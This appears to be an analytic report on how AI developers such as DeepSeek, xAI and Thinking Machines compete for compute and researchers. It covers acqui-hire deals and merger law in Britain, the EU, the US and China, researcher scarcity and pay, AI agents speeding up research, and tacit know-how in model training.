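DeepSeek-V3 followed in December 2024. Mixture-of-experts models work badly if a few experts receive most of the tokens, and developers had usually dealt with this by adding a penalty to the training objective. The penalty can interfere with the model's learning, so DeepSeek found a way to balance the experts without it. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens and reported that it performed comparably to the leading closed models.

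DeepSeek reports that the full training of V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, or about eight weeks on the roughly 2,000 chips it used. If xAI could have divided the same work perfectly among the first 100,000 chips at Colossus, it would have needed about 28 hours.

V3's well-known price of about $6 million is the cost of these chip hours at roughly $2 each. It leaves out earlier experiments, failed runs, salaries and the purchase of the chips. Zegart and Johnston cite estimates that put the true cost of compute closer to half a billion dollars. DeepSeek spent far less than its American competitors, but the $6 million figure greatly exaggerates the difference.

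In January 2025, about 18 months after its founding, DeepSeek released R1, which was built on its V3 model and was comparable to OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tasks. The team had first tried training a model by reinforcement learning alone, without worked examples. That model learned to reason but mixed languages in its writing, so the team trained R1 on a small set of examples before the reinforcement learning.

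OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Doing so could have saved DeepSeek a good deal of work on data and post-training.

R1 brought DeepSeek to the frontier, or very close to it, but the company has since fallen behind. In October 2026, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, from another Chinese developer, each scored 32 on the revised Artificial Analysis index, the highest score among models with downloadable weights. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, and Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, scored 36. DeepSeek was also no longer the strongest Chinese developer, as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were not yet available, scored 46.

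The gap was largest in scientific work. V4.1 Flash completed 13% of the tasks on Terminal-Bench-Science, while GPT-6 Astra completed 63%. The gap was much smaller in coding, where V4.1 Flash scored 28% and Opus 5.5 scored 46% on a test of whether a project's maintainer would accept the model's changes.

### The three companies in pairs

| | xAI | Thinking Machines Lab | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
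| Launch | July 2023 | February 2025 | July 2023 |
| Experience at the start | Eleven founders, mostly from leading Western companies | About 30 people, many from OpenAI | Few people from leading Western laboratories |
| Chips | About 200,000 at Colossus | Undisclosed, probably far fewer | About 2,000 for V3 |
| First strong model | Grok 3, after 19 months | Inkling, after 17 months | R1, after 18 months |
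| Standing at release | Competitive with the best | About 19 points behind the leader | About level with OpenAI's o1 |

xAI and Thinking Machines both started with experienced researchers, and the main difference between them was compute. xAI got to the frontier and Thinking Machines has not, which is what one would expect if compute is the limit. The comparison is less decisive than it looks, because xAI was 19 months old when it released Grok 3 and at 17 months still had only Grok 2. Thinking Machines may need more time. It also spent part of its first year on a fine-tuning service, lost co-founders sooner, and had to aim at a frontier that had moved a long way since early 2025.

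DeepSeek had fewer people from leading laboratories than xAI and far fewer chips, yet it released R1 within a month of xAI's Grok 3. At that time, a company could evidently reach the frontier, or come very close, without a famous founding team or a huge cluster.

DeepSeek must have had something that made up for both. High-Flyer's engineers and machines gave it a head start, the published research was good, and its core group seems to have stayed together. That fits the idea that know-how builds up inside an organization, although OpenAI's accusation, if true, would also be part of the explanation. The two companies' later results give more support to the view that compute matters. xAI was back near the top in August 2026, while DeepSeek fell well behind as frontier models became larger and developers spent more on reinforcement learning. However, xAI had help from Cursor, and DeepSeek is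 not known to have had a comparable partner.

Thinking Machines and DeepSeek both worked with modest amounts of compute, so they differ mainly in their teams' experience at leading Western laboratories. A model's pretraining compute is roughly six times its active parameters times its training tokens. By that estimate, Thinking Machines' first model, Inkling, took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, more than three times the roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ that DeepSeek used for V3. The two companies were almost the same age when they released these models, but Inkling was much further from the frontier of its day than V3 was.

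Experience at OpenAI therefore gave Thinking Machines no visible advantage over DeepSeek, though it may still have helped. In January 2025 a company could get close to the frontier by adding reasoning to a good base model, but by July 2026 it also had to train agents for long tasks. DeepSeek also had more people. About 150 worked on research and engineering for V3 alone, while Thinking Machines had about 100 employees in total. Neither company has published how much compute it used for experiments, which may have been far more than it used in the final runs.

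Thinking Machines built Inkling on DeepSeek's published design and hired people from xAI, so part of what it knew came from the other two companies. Meta hired staff from both xAI and Thinking Machines.

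## How the law limits moving teams and their knowledge

A researcher in California can usually leave for a competitor at any time, but competition authorities may take months to review the purchase of a whole startup. License-and-hire deals let a company take on a startup's team under the rules for hiring individuals. Authorities in Europe and the US have been considering since 2024 whether merger law should apply to these deals.

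### Filing thresholds and the time saved

In the US, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department before large purchases of voting shares or assets. The basic threshold in 2026 is $133.9 million. The companies must then wait 30 days before completing the deal. If the authorities ask for more documents, the wait continues until 30 days after the companies supply them, and collecting them often takes months.

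A license-and-hire deal can be far above the threshold and still need no filing, because the buyer gets no shares and employees don't count as assets. An exclusive license can count as an asset because it shuts everyone else out of the technology, but a non-exclusive one doesn't, since the startup can still use the technology and license it to others. Meta's 49% stake in Scale AI consisted of nonvoting shares, which don't trigger a filing under the act either. The authorities can still challenge a deal that needed no filing if it harms competition, but by then the team has usually moved.

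Avoiding the filing saves the 30-day wait and a few weeks of preparation if the purchase raises no concerns. If the purchase would have led to a full investigation, avoiding the filing saves about a year, going by the average that Hutchinson cites. Meta's new lab released its first model after 282 days, so a year's wait at the start would have more than doubled that time.

The Justice Department began investigating Nvidia's deal with Groq shortly after the companies announced it on December 24, 2025. The investigation had reached no reported conclusion by September 9, 2026, more than eight months later, but the people Nvidia hired did not have to wait for the outcome before joining.

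### Britain's ruling on Inflection

In *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) explained why hiring a team can amount to a merger. The test in British law is whether two "enterprises" have ceased to be distinct. An enterprise is all or part of a business's activities, and doesn't have to be a company.

An enterprise is hard to distinguish from what the courts call bare assets, such as equipment or staff that a buyer could have found separately on the open market. In a 2015 case about the ferry operator SeaFrance, the Supreme Court held that a buyer has acquired an enterprise if it gains something extra because the assets had already worked together, and if the old activity continues to some degree.

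Microsoft argued that it had acquired only bare assets. Each employee had resigned and accepted a separate offer, no offer depended on how many colleagues accepted, and a few had stayed or gone elsewhere. Inflection still owned Pi and all its intellectual property. Microsoft said it had taken the license so that its new employees could use their know-how without risking a lawsuit.

The CMA disagreed. Microsoft had secured the waiver of legal claims before it made the offers, which were conditional on it. It got a team with established projects, shared know-how and ways of working, which could start on Microsoft's products immediately. The same number of people who had never worked together could not have done that. Inflection's new staff needed help from the people who had left, and Microsoft agreed to lend some of them back for engineering support.

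The CMA concluded that the team and its know-how would have counted as an enterprise even without the license. It reasoned that because AI products become obsolete quickly, the intellectual property keeps little value unless a capable team continues to develop it. Microsoft had also acquired computing clusters, though the CMA did not need them for its conclusion. If Inflection's team already knew these clusters, unfamiliar equipment is a less likely reason for the team's slow start at Microsoft.

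The CMA also had to show that the deal was large enough to review. Inflection earned too little in Britain to meet the revenue test, so the CMA used another test. Under that test, the merged businesses must supply at least 25% of some product, and the deal must increase that share. The CMA counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's because Microsoft could influence OpenAI's policy. Together they had 60–70% of British visits to the chatbot websites in the data, and Inflection's Pi added no more than five percentage points.

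The CMA cleared the deal on September 4, 2024, because Inflection had not been an important competitor. Pi had few British users, and their number had not kept growing. Other developers could copy its features, including its emotional intelligence, and potential business customers did not find Inflection's models more attractive than the alternatives.

A team can therefore be valuable enough to count as a business while its products are too weak for regulators to block the deal. Many startups willing to sell will be in this position, since those with popular products have less reason to sell. The CMA considered Inflection's plans as well as its current users, so it might have decided differently about a startup with few customers but a much more promising model.

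### The European Commission and Germany

The European Commission (2024) also considered the deal a merger, because it gave Microsoft everything needed to take over Inflection's position in AI models and chatbots. The deal fell below the thresholds for an EU review, but seven member states asked the Commission to examine it anyway. On September 3, 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the biotechnology companies Illumina and GRAIL that countries can't refer a merger to the Commission if they have no power to review it themselves. All seven withdrew their requests, and the Commission made no decision. The Dutch authority, ACM, explained that it did not yet have the power to examine deals below its own thresholds.

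Germany's cartel office previously thought it could not treat hiring as a merger, according to Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Microsoft Inflection direct hiring as a new challenge for merger control* (2025). But in *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024), the office called Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff and the accompanying license, taken together, a de facto takeover. Germany can review a deal worth more than €400 million even if the startup has almost no revenue, but the startup must have substantial operations in the country. The office dropped the case because Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had too few German users to meet that requirement.

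All three authorities agreed that the deal was a merger, but none stopped it. Inflection's small size was a bigger obstacle for them than the legal definition of a merger. Some European countries can "call in" deals below their usual thresholds, and in June 2026 the EU's network of competition authorities published a joint statement on how to use such powers, according to Willkie's *European Competition Network issues joint statement on merger call-in mechanisms* (2026). A startup with more European users than Inflection could well face a longer review.

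### Investigations in the US

In January 2026 the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency was "beginning to examine these acqui-hires" to see whether companies were using them to avoid merger review (The Star's *US FTC to scrutinize Big Tech's talent acquisition deals, Bloomberg News reports* (2026)). WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026) describes a separate concern among officials that such deals may weaken young competitors, whether or not the companies should have filed for merger review.

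On February 4, Senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) wrote to the FTC and the Justice Department about the Scale AI, Windsurf and Groq deals. They called the deals de facto mergers and urged the agencies to block or reverse any that broke the law. They also quoted a federal rule that requires the agencies to disregard any device companies use to avoid a filing and to judge the substance of the deal instead.

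The senators' argument is strongest for Groq, which competed directly with Nvidia in inference chips. For Scale, the senators cited its loss of customers and its job cuts, which covered 200 employees and 500 contractors, but Scale had not competed with Meta.

Their letter also lists earlier investigations, which the table combines with the more recent news about Groq.

| Deal | US authority | Last reported step |
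|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | FTC | Opened an investigation in June 2024 |
| Amazon and Adept | FTC | Began an informal inquiry in July 2024 |
| Google and Character.AI | Justice Department | Still investigating in February 2026 |
| Nvidia and Groq | Justice Department | Had sent Nvidia a formal request for information by September 2026 |

Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) puts the price of the Groq deal at $17 billion, less than the $20 billion in earlier reports. The Justice Department could fine Nvidia but is unlikely to try to reverse the deal. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, explains that a case would be hard to win because antitrust law generally focuses on changes in who controls a company, and a non-exclusive license doesn't transfer control.

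The maximum fine for failing to file is a little over $53,000 a day, which would hardly matter to Nvidia. If Nvidia had been in violation from the day of the announcement until September 9, it would have owed up to about $14 million, less than 0.1% of the deal's price. Reversing the deal would be a serious penalty, but a court can't order engineers to return to their old employer, so it could cancel the license much more easily than it could put the team back together.

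### The case for allowing the deals

Nvidia's spokesperson said the Groq deal promoted innovation, rewarded entrepreneurs and benefited consumers. As Stanciuc points out, this is a defense of the result and doesn't address whether Nvidia chose the structure to avoid review. Nvidia can also argue that Groq still exists and can license its technology to others, though Groq may no longer be able to compete as it did.

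Defenders can also argue that these deals help companies challenge the leaders. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta were behind in AI models when they hired their teams. According to evidence the CMA received, the deal with Microsoft gave Inflection's former staff the money to keep working on consumer AI. Investors may also be more willing to fund startups if they can recover their money when a company can't afford to train its next model.

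This argument is strongest when the buyer trails the market leader and the startup was running out of options, as Adept may have been. It doesn't apply to Nvidia's deal with Groq, because Nvidia already led in AI chips. Even for Microsoft and Amazon, any benefit to competition took more than two years to arrive.

### Non-competes in California and Britain

A non-compete clause bars an employee from joining a competitor for some time after leaving. California has refused to enforce most of these clauses since 1872, and since 2024 its law has also covered contracts signed elsewhere. This helps explain why Meta could hire people from OpenAI in June 2025 and put them to work almost immediately. The FTC tried to ban non-competes nationwide, but a court struck down its rule in 2024 and the agency dropped its appeal in 2025.

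California does allow a non-compete for an owner who sells a business, so a company that buys a startup outright can stop the founders from competing with it for a while. In a license-and-hire deal, the buyer gets the team sooner, but the founders usually don't sell it their shares, so the exception probably doesn't apply and the buyer has less power to keep the team.

English courts enforce a non-compete if it goes no further than necessary to protect a legitimate business interest. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding some staff in Britain to non-competes of up to a year, while continuing to pay them. A researcher who sits out a year keeps their general skills, but much of what they know about current methods will be out of date.

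### General skill and trade secrets

Even in California, employees can't take trade secrets to a new employer. US law defines a trade secret as information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. Employees may keep using their general skill and experience, such as the ability to recognize an unstable training run. But the exact mixture of data used to train an unreleased model is probably a trade secret, even if a researcher remembers it without copying any files.

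Much of what an experienced researcher knows lies somewhere in between. Someone who remembers that a costly experiment failed at one company will avoid repeating it at the next. That knowledge may be a protected secret, but the old employer would struggle to prove that anyone had used it. California courts also won't bar people from a job just because they would inevitably draw on what they know.

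Companies have a better chance in court when they can point to copied files. In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, accusing him of copying confidential material about Grok before accepting a job at OpenAI. A judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI there. In September xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI's staff to get xAI's secrets. In February 2026 the judge dismissed that complaint because xAI had not plausibly alleged misconduct by OpenAI itself, but let xAI file a revised version.

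Hiring a founder can still be expensive if there is good evidence that the founder took confidential files from a former employer. In 2016 Uber bought Otto, a self-driving truck startup founded by Anthony Levandowski, who had just left Google. Google's sister company Waymo sued Uber, accusing Levandowski of downloading thousands of confidential files, and Uber settled in 2018 for shares worth about $245 million.

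A license removes most of this risk, as Microsoft told the CMA. The recruits can use their old code and methods openly, and nobody has to work out which parts of their knowledge are secret. A company that hires individuals from several competitors, as Meta did, gets no such permission, so its recruits have to rebuild their tools without copying the old ones.

### China and Manus

China's government has limited the movement of a team more directly, by reversing Meta's acquisition of the startup Butterfly Effect. The startup, which had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, made Manus, an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports. In 2025 it raised $75 million in a round led by the American investor Benchmark, then closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and moved to Singapore. Meta bought it that December for more than $2 billion.

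Chinese authorities soon began an investigation, and in the spring of 2026 they blocked the deal on national security grounds, even though Manus had moved to Singapore. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, ordered the purchase reversed. Meta said it had complied fully with the law, according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026). China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) presents the order as part of an effort to keep American companies from acquiring Chinese AI talent and intellectual property.

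By June, Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems, and the founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*, 2026). In August, Manus announced its return to independence. It told some users that it would delete everything they had generated since December 29, the day Meta acquired it, and gave them until August 23 to make copies (*Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal*, 2026).

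Meta and Manus could separate their systems and delete data, but they couldn't make people forget what they had learned from each other over more than seven months. Meta was building its own Muse assistant during that time, though it isn't known whether anyone from Manus contributed.

By early September the founders, Xiao Hong, Zhang Tao and Ji Yichao, were running Manus again as what they called an independent agent lab. Its ownership was still unsettled, and the Chinese technology company Tencent was being discussed as a possible largest shareholder, according to China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026).

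## How scarce frontier researchers are

Companies pay so much for AI teams partly because they believe very few people can build a frontier model. Developers don't publish lists of who led their training runs, so outsiders have to estimate how many such people there are from staff figures and the credits in technical reports.

### Counting the people

Total headcount is much too broad a measure of how many frontier researchers a company has. Anthropic had roughly 5,000 employees in June 2026, according to Mentat's *The first frontier lab files*, an anonymous web page, but that figure presumably includes sales, legal and support staff. Even "researcher" can be a broad term. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses it for everyone in the company's research organization, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

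Zeki Data's count of 20,900 research and advanced engineering staff at ten companies is a better starting point, but many of them don't work on language models. Among people joining and leaving DeepMind, 16–19% specialize in language and multimodal models. If the same share applied to all the staff Zeki counted, there would be between 3,300 and 4,000 such specialists. DeepMind's share may be unusually low, though, because it does a lot of natural science.

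Author lists suggest a similar number. OpenAI credited 265 people on o1, and about 150 people did the research and engineering for DeepSeek-V3. A dozen developers with teams of that size would employ 1,800 to 3,200 people in total. Some of the people listed contributed only briefly, and the lists leave out others who did essential work on earlier models.

Far fewer people must have led a frontier training run. Gemini had four co-leads, and the K2 Team listed 13 people under pretraining and its infrastructure. Six laboratories had a model above 50 points on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026. If each had trained four generations of large models, with three to ten people in charge each time, there would have been 72 to 240 leadership positions. Fewer people than that have held them, because the same people often lead several generations.

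| Group | Rough size | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Research and advanced engineering staff at ten companies | 20,900 | A real count from public information, but far too broad |
| Specialists in large language models at leading developers | 2,000 to 4,000 | Could be wrong by a factor of two |
| People who have led a frontier training run | 50 to 200 | A guess based on the size of leadership teams; could be wrong by a factor of three |

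The pool of frontier researchers also grows, because every large training run gives more people experience. An engineer can learn to do research within months, as one did at Poolside. Learning to lead a training run takes longer, because even a large company does only a few a year.

### What companies pay per person

Dividing the price of a license-and-hire deal by the number of staff who moved gives a crude price per person.

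| Deal | Price | Staff | Price per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, 2024 | $650 million | about 70 | $9 million |
| Amazon and Adept, 2024 | about $440 million | about 40 | $11 million |
| Google and Windsurf, 2025 | $2.4 billion | about 50 at most | $48 million |
| Nvidia and Poolside, 2026 | $6 billion | 109 offered jobs | $55 million |

By this measure, the price rose about sixfold in less than two and a half years. But the figures overstate the price of labor, because the money also pays for a license and compensates investors. For its $6 billion, Nvidia also got the right to use software that its existing engineers can run. If the software accounted for half of the value, the price per team member would fall to about $27 million.

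The price of the Adept deal depended heavily on how much the startup had raised, because investors roughly got their money back. If they had invested half as much, Amazon could probably have hired the same 40 people for little more than half the price.

The calculation also leaves out the salaries and shares the buyer gives its new employees, so it isn't the full cost of hiring them either. And it treats everyone as equally valuable, which buyers don't believe. Google paid $2.7 billion in the Character.AI deal mainly to get one person back.

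Offers to individuals are better evidence of scarcity than licensing deals because the amounts don't include payment for a license or to investors. Packages for people at OpenAI and Google reportedly ranged from $1 million to $100 million, and Matt Deitke reportedly accepted $250 million over four years. A hundredfold range suggests that companies consider a few people extremely scarce and the other few thousand specialists much easier to replace.

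### How one researcher can be worth $250 million

A developer's spending on compute explains much of this pay. Anthropic alone has compute commitments of roughly $800 billion (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), though much of that computing will presumably serve customers.

Suppose a developer spends a quarter of that amount, $200 billion, on research and training over four years, or $50 billion a year. A new recruit finds a method that produces equally good models with 1% less compute, which saves $500 million a year. If a colleague would have found the same method six months later, the recruit's contribution is worth only half a year's savings, or $250 million, which is still enough to cover Deitke's entire package.

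The same discovery would be worth $1 million to a startup that spends $200 million a year on compute. The largest developers can therefore outbid startups for the same person, even if the startups' founders judge that person's ability perfectly.

The company has to make the offer before it knows what the recruit will find. If only one in ten such recruits makes a discovery of this kind, that discovery has to save 10% for the hiring to pay for itself. Meta's tenfold saving in pretraining compute shows that gains of that size do happen, though many people contributed to it.

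High value alone doesn't lead to high pay. If a thousand people could reliably find that 1%, they would compete for the job and the salary would fall. Extreme offers make sense only if the budget is huge and the company believes it would struggle to find someone else as good.

### Where AI workers go

The competition for AI workers began long before these deals. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used about 535 million employment records to trace moves between listed companies in the US, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. It counted a job as AI-related if its title or description contained any of 213 terms, and a move as an AI move if the person left such a job.

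The top tenth of companies by hiring took 73.0% of the AI workers who moved in 2022, up from 55.8% in 2010. For other workers, the top tenth's share stayed near 83%. AI hiring was still less concentrated than hiring of other workers, but the gap was closing quickly.

Past success in recruiting also helped companies more with AI workers than with others. Li and colleagues estimate that a US company that had already attracted ten times as many AI workers as another could expect about eleven times as many new ones, compared with about nine times as many for the same lead in other workers.

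Even so, the leading companies changed often. Li and colleagues ranked companies by PageRank, a score that gives a company more credit for recruits from employers that are themselves attractive, and called the top tenth the core. In the US AI network, an average of 72.6% of the core kept their place each year, compared with 90.5% in the network for other workers. In Southeast Asia, the figures were 32.0% and 79.8%. A small group of companies took most of the workers, but companies outside it had a realistic chance of joining.

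The study covers AI workers in general, few of whom have trained a large language model. JPMorgan Chase, Walmart and General Motors were among the ten most central US companies in 2022. The data end just as ChatGPT appeared and include only listed companies, so OpenAI and Anthropic are missing.

Li and colleagues also found that a company's position in the network was linked to its market value, beyond the effect of its AI workforce's size. A one-standard-deviation improvement in position went with a market value about 2.3% higher the next year. The link with earnings was weaker, so investors and job seekers may have just liked the same companies.

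*AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025), a study of more than 16,000 US companies, found that hiring AI workers raised productivity significantly if they came from employers that had few layers of management and ran many quick experiments. Recruits from other employers brought little benefit. The study covered companies that use AI, not model developers in particular. If the same is true of model developers, headcounts overstate the pool of useful recruits.

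### How long researchers stay

A shortage is worse for an employer whose researchers keep leaving, but Zeki's ratios of hires to departures can't be converted into retention rates without growth figures for the same group of staff. If Anthropic and OpenAI had both doubled their staff in 2025, their ratios of 22 and 5.7 would imply departures equal to about 5% of Anthropic's starting workforce and 21% of OpenAI's. If OpenAI had grown by only a quarter, its figure would also be about 5%.

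Retention is easier to measure for small groups of known people, and it varies widely. xAI lost all its co-founders within three years, and Amazon lost at least about a third of the people it hired from Adept within two. DeepSeek may have kept its whole core group for longer.

Founders and famous recruits get far more outside offers than their colleagues, so these figures probably understate retention among ordinary researchers. Still, they suggest that a company recruiting famous researchers should expect to replace some of them within two years.

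### Researchers and chips in one equation

How much a shortage of researchers matters depends on whether chips can take their place. Economists describe this with a production function, which relates output to the inputs that produce it. A common form is

R = (γKʳ + (1 − γ)Lʳ)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

R is research output, K is the compute available for research, L is the number of researchers and γ is the weight given to compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. Compute and researchers are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case a shortage of either limits what the other can contribute. If σ is 1, the formula simplifies to R = K^γ L^(1 − γ).

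The table shows how output changes if a laboratory hires more researchers of equal quality but gets no more chips. Both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight.

| Researchers multiplied by | σ = 2.58 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 | σ close to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 35 | 10 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ, which measures how easily companies can substitute computing power for researchers. Their data covered OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations of one company in one year. They measured how the ratio of research compute to staff changed as wages rose relative to the price of computing. Their first estimate of σ was 2.58, which implies that substitution is easy.

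They then measured compute differently. A laboratory wants to test ideas on models nearly as large as its best one, and those models keep growing. So they divided research compute by the compute used for training, to get the number of near-frontier experiments the company could run. This gave an estimate of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers don't help unless the company can also run more experiments.

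The two estimates differ because they are based on different prices for computing. In both, wages became a smaller share of total spending. One uses the price of a unit of computing, which fell sharply relative to wages. If a company spends a larger share of its budget on computing as it gets cheaper, it is probably substituting computing for researchers. The other uses the cost of a near-frontier experiment, which rose faster than wages because the models grew so quickly. A company that spends a growing share of its budget on experiments even as they become more expensive probably can't do without them.

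Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions. The first has better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of frontier models should not have changed the answer. Their headcounts also mix researchers with other staff.

The compute figures are the weakest part of the analysis. Whitfill and Wu had one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. The second version therefore assumes that the number of experiments never changed, though that is the quantity it was supposed to measure. Eiso Kant's remark that most of Poolside's spending came before the final training run suggests the ratio can be very different at other companies.

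Poolside's experience fits the second estimate better, because the company still had its researchers when it lost its planned cluster and had to stop trying to match the frontier. But a startup that can't raise money for chips can't easily hire more people instead, so the case doesn't settle the question.

### AI agents as extra researchers

If AI agents can do research, a company can add to its workforce without hiring anyone. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks also changed, so some of the improvement may have come from researchers learning what to delegate.

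AI agents' success depends heavily on the kind of work. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for running models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). OpenAI's researchers still complained about the agents' research judgment. They credited people with the ideas they reviewed from GPT-6 Astra's development, but said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

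The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, up from just over $600 in mid-August. Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000, about a hundredth of Deitke's reported annual pay. Agents therefore cost far less than the scarcest people, but they mostly do the work of less scarce ones. In a survey that posed a hypothetical choice to 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents.

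Whether AI agents end the shortage depends on the tasks they can't do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that all have to be done, some only by people. Cheaper agents add more labor to the tasks AI can already do. More capable agents also reduce the number of tasks that need a person, which relieves the shortage more directly. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to become the main obstacle. It reported in September that agents did very little high-level planning, and that people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

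Even agents that could do every research task would need chips for their experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labor, compute for experiments, compute for running the agents and compute for training as separate limits on progress. If Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is right, a laboratory that adds thousands of agents without expanding its computing cluster will gain little.

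Some evidence suggests that agents already speed up progress at a leading laboratory. The evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research and found that its models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. The estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other laboratories' models, and it is based on well-defined tasks, which AI handles best.

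### Whether agents help leaders or followers

Followers have the most to gain from agents in one respect, because they are short of experienced staff. OpenAI reports that agents are especially good at troubleshooting research infrastructure, and one team there stopped holding help sessions for researchers. A newly assembled team could use similar help while it learns unfamiliar systems. It can also buy access to good agents immediately, instead of spending months recruiting.

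Leaders have the stronger position for now. As The Rundown AI points out, a developer of frontier models can use them internally first. Followers have to use the models on sale, and a supplier can cut off their access, as Anthropic did with Windsurf. Leaders also have more practice using AI. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025, and that adoption outside the company was lower and more uneven.

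Leading AI companies don't share everything they learn about using agents, either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

Among companies trailing the leading labs, AI agents probably help those with large clusters most. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon can run thousands of agents and test the agents' ideas on large models. A small company such as Thinking Machines can rent the same agents but would soon run short of chips for the experiments they propose.

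## How much know-how stays with the organization

A company that hires a scarce researcher doesn't get everything that made the person productive, because some of it was in the old employer's code and data and some depended on colleagues who stayed behind. Studies of laser builders, stock analysts and startup employees show roughly how much people lose when they move. A statistical study of 809 language models instead estimates how much a developer's own methods add to what its chips can do.

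### Know-how in model training

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi described tacit knowledge in 1966 by remarking that "we can know more than we can tell". Model training involves all the kinds of tacit knowledge that *Hivemind* (2026), a paper on knowledge sharing at work, lists as typical: the reasons behind design choices, awareness of past failures, a team's conventions, and unwritten rules of thumb.

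The loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, can jump suddenly in the middle of a long training run because of a bad batch of data, a faulty chip, an overly large learning step or a rounding error. A manual can list these causes, but an engineer who has watched many runs may recognize the likely one from the shape of the loss curve. Guessing wrong is expensive because a cluster of 10,000 chips, at $2 an hour per chip, costs $480,000 a day whether or not the run is making progress.

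Deciding which small experiments to trust also takes experience. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A team can therefore compare two methods using little compute by training a small model with each. But suppose one model's loss is 0.5% lower, and repeating a run from a different random starting point changes the loss by 0.3%. The team has to judge whether the gain is real and whether it would hold in a model a thousand times larger. The best guide is a record of which earlier gains held in larger models, and only an organization that has trained many large models has one.

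Recipes for mixing training data are harder to transfer to a new employer than they look. A researcher may remember that a mixture with 30% code worked well, but the best share could be quite different if the new employer filters its code differently. Failed experiments are easy to forget because researchers seldom publish them and the people who ran them move on.

| Task | What one person can carry | What needs the group | What sits in code and data |
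|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing an unstable run | A sense of which causes to check first | Specialists in chips, software and data who can work through it together | Logs, saved copies of the model, old fixes |
| Choosing small experiments | Judgment about which gains will last | A shared standard of evidence | Results of past runs at many sizes |
| Mixing data | Rough proportions | Quick feedback from the people who test the model | The cleaned data and the filters |
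| Remembering failures | The most painful ones | Knowing whom to ask | Searchable records of experiments |

A company that recruits people one by one gets their judgment, but not their working relationships or their former employer's records. Hiring a whole team also brings many of those relationships, and a license like the one Nvidia bought from Poolside adds the software.

Know-how doesn't have to stay in experts' heads. According to *Hivemind*, people often fail to share what they know because they are too busy to explain it or don't know who needs it. Software that records every experiment solves part of that problem. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that language models can also infer experts' unwritten rules from their decisions and pass them on to novices. If this works for model training, a company will lose less know-how when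 its experts leave.

### Seven laboratories and a laser

The classic study of tacit knowledge in a laboratory is about the TEA laser, a type of gas laser. A Canadian defense laboratory first got one working in 1968 but kept it secret until early 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simplest version could make another in a few days.

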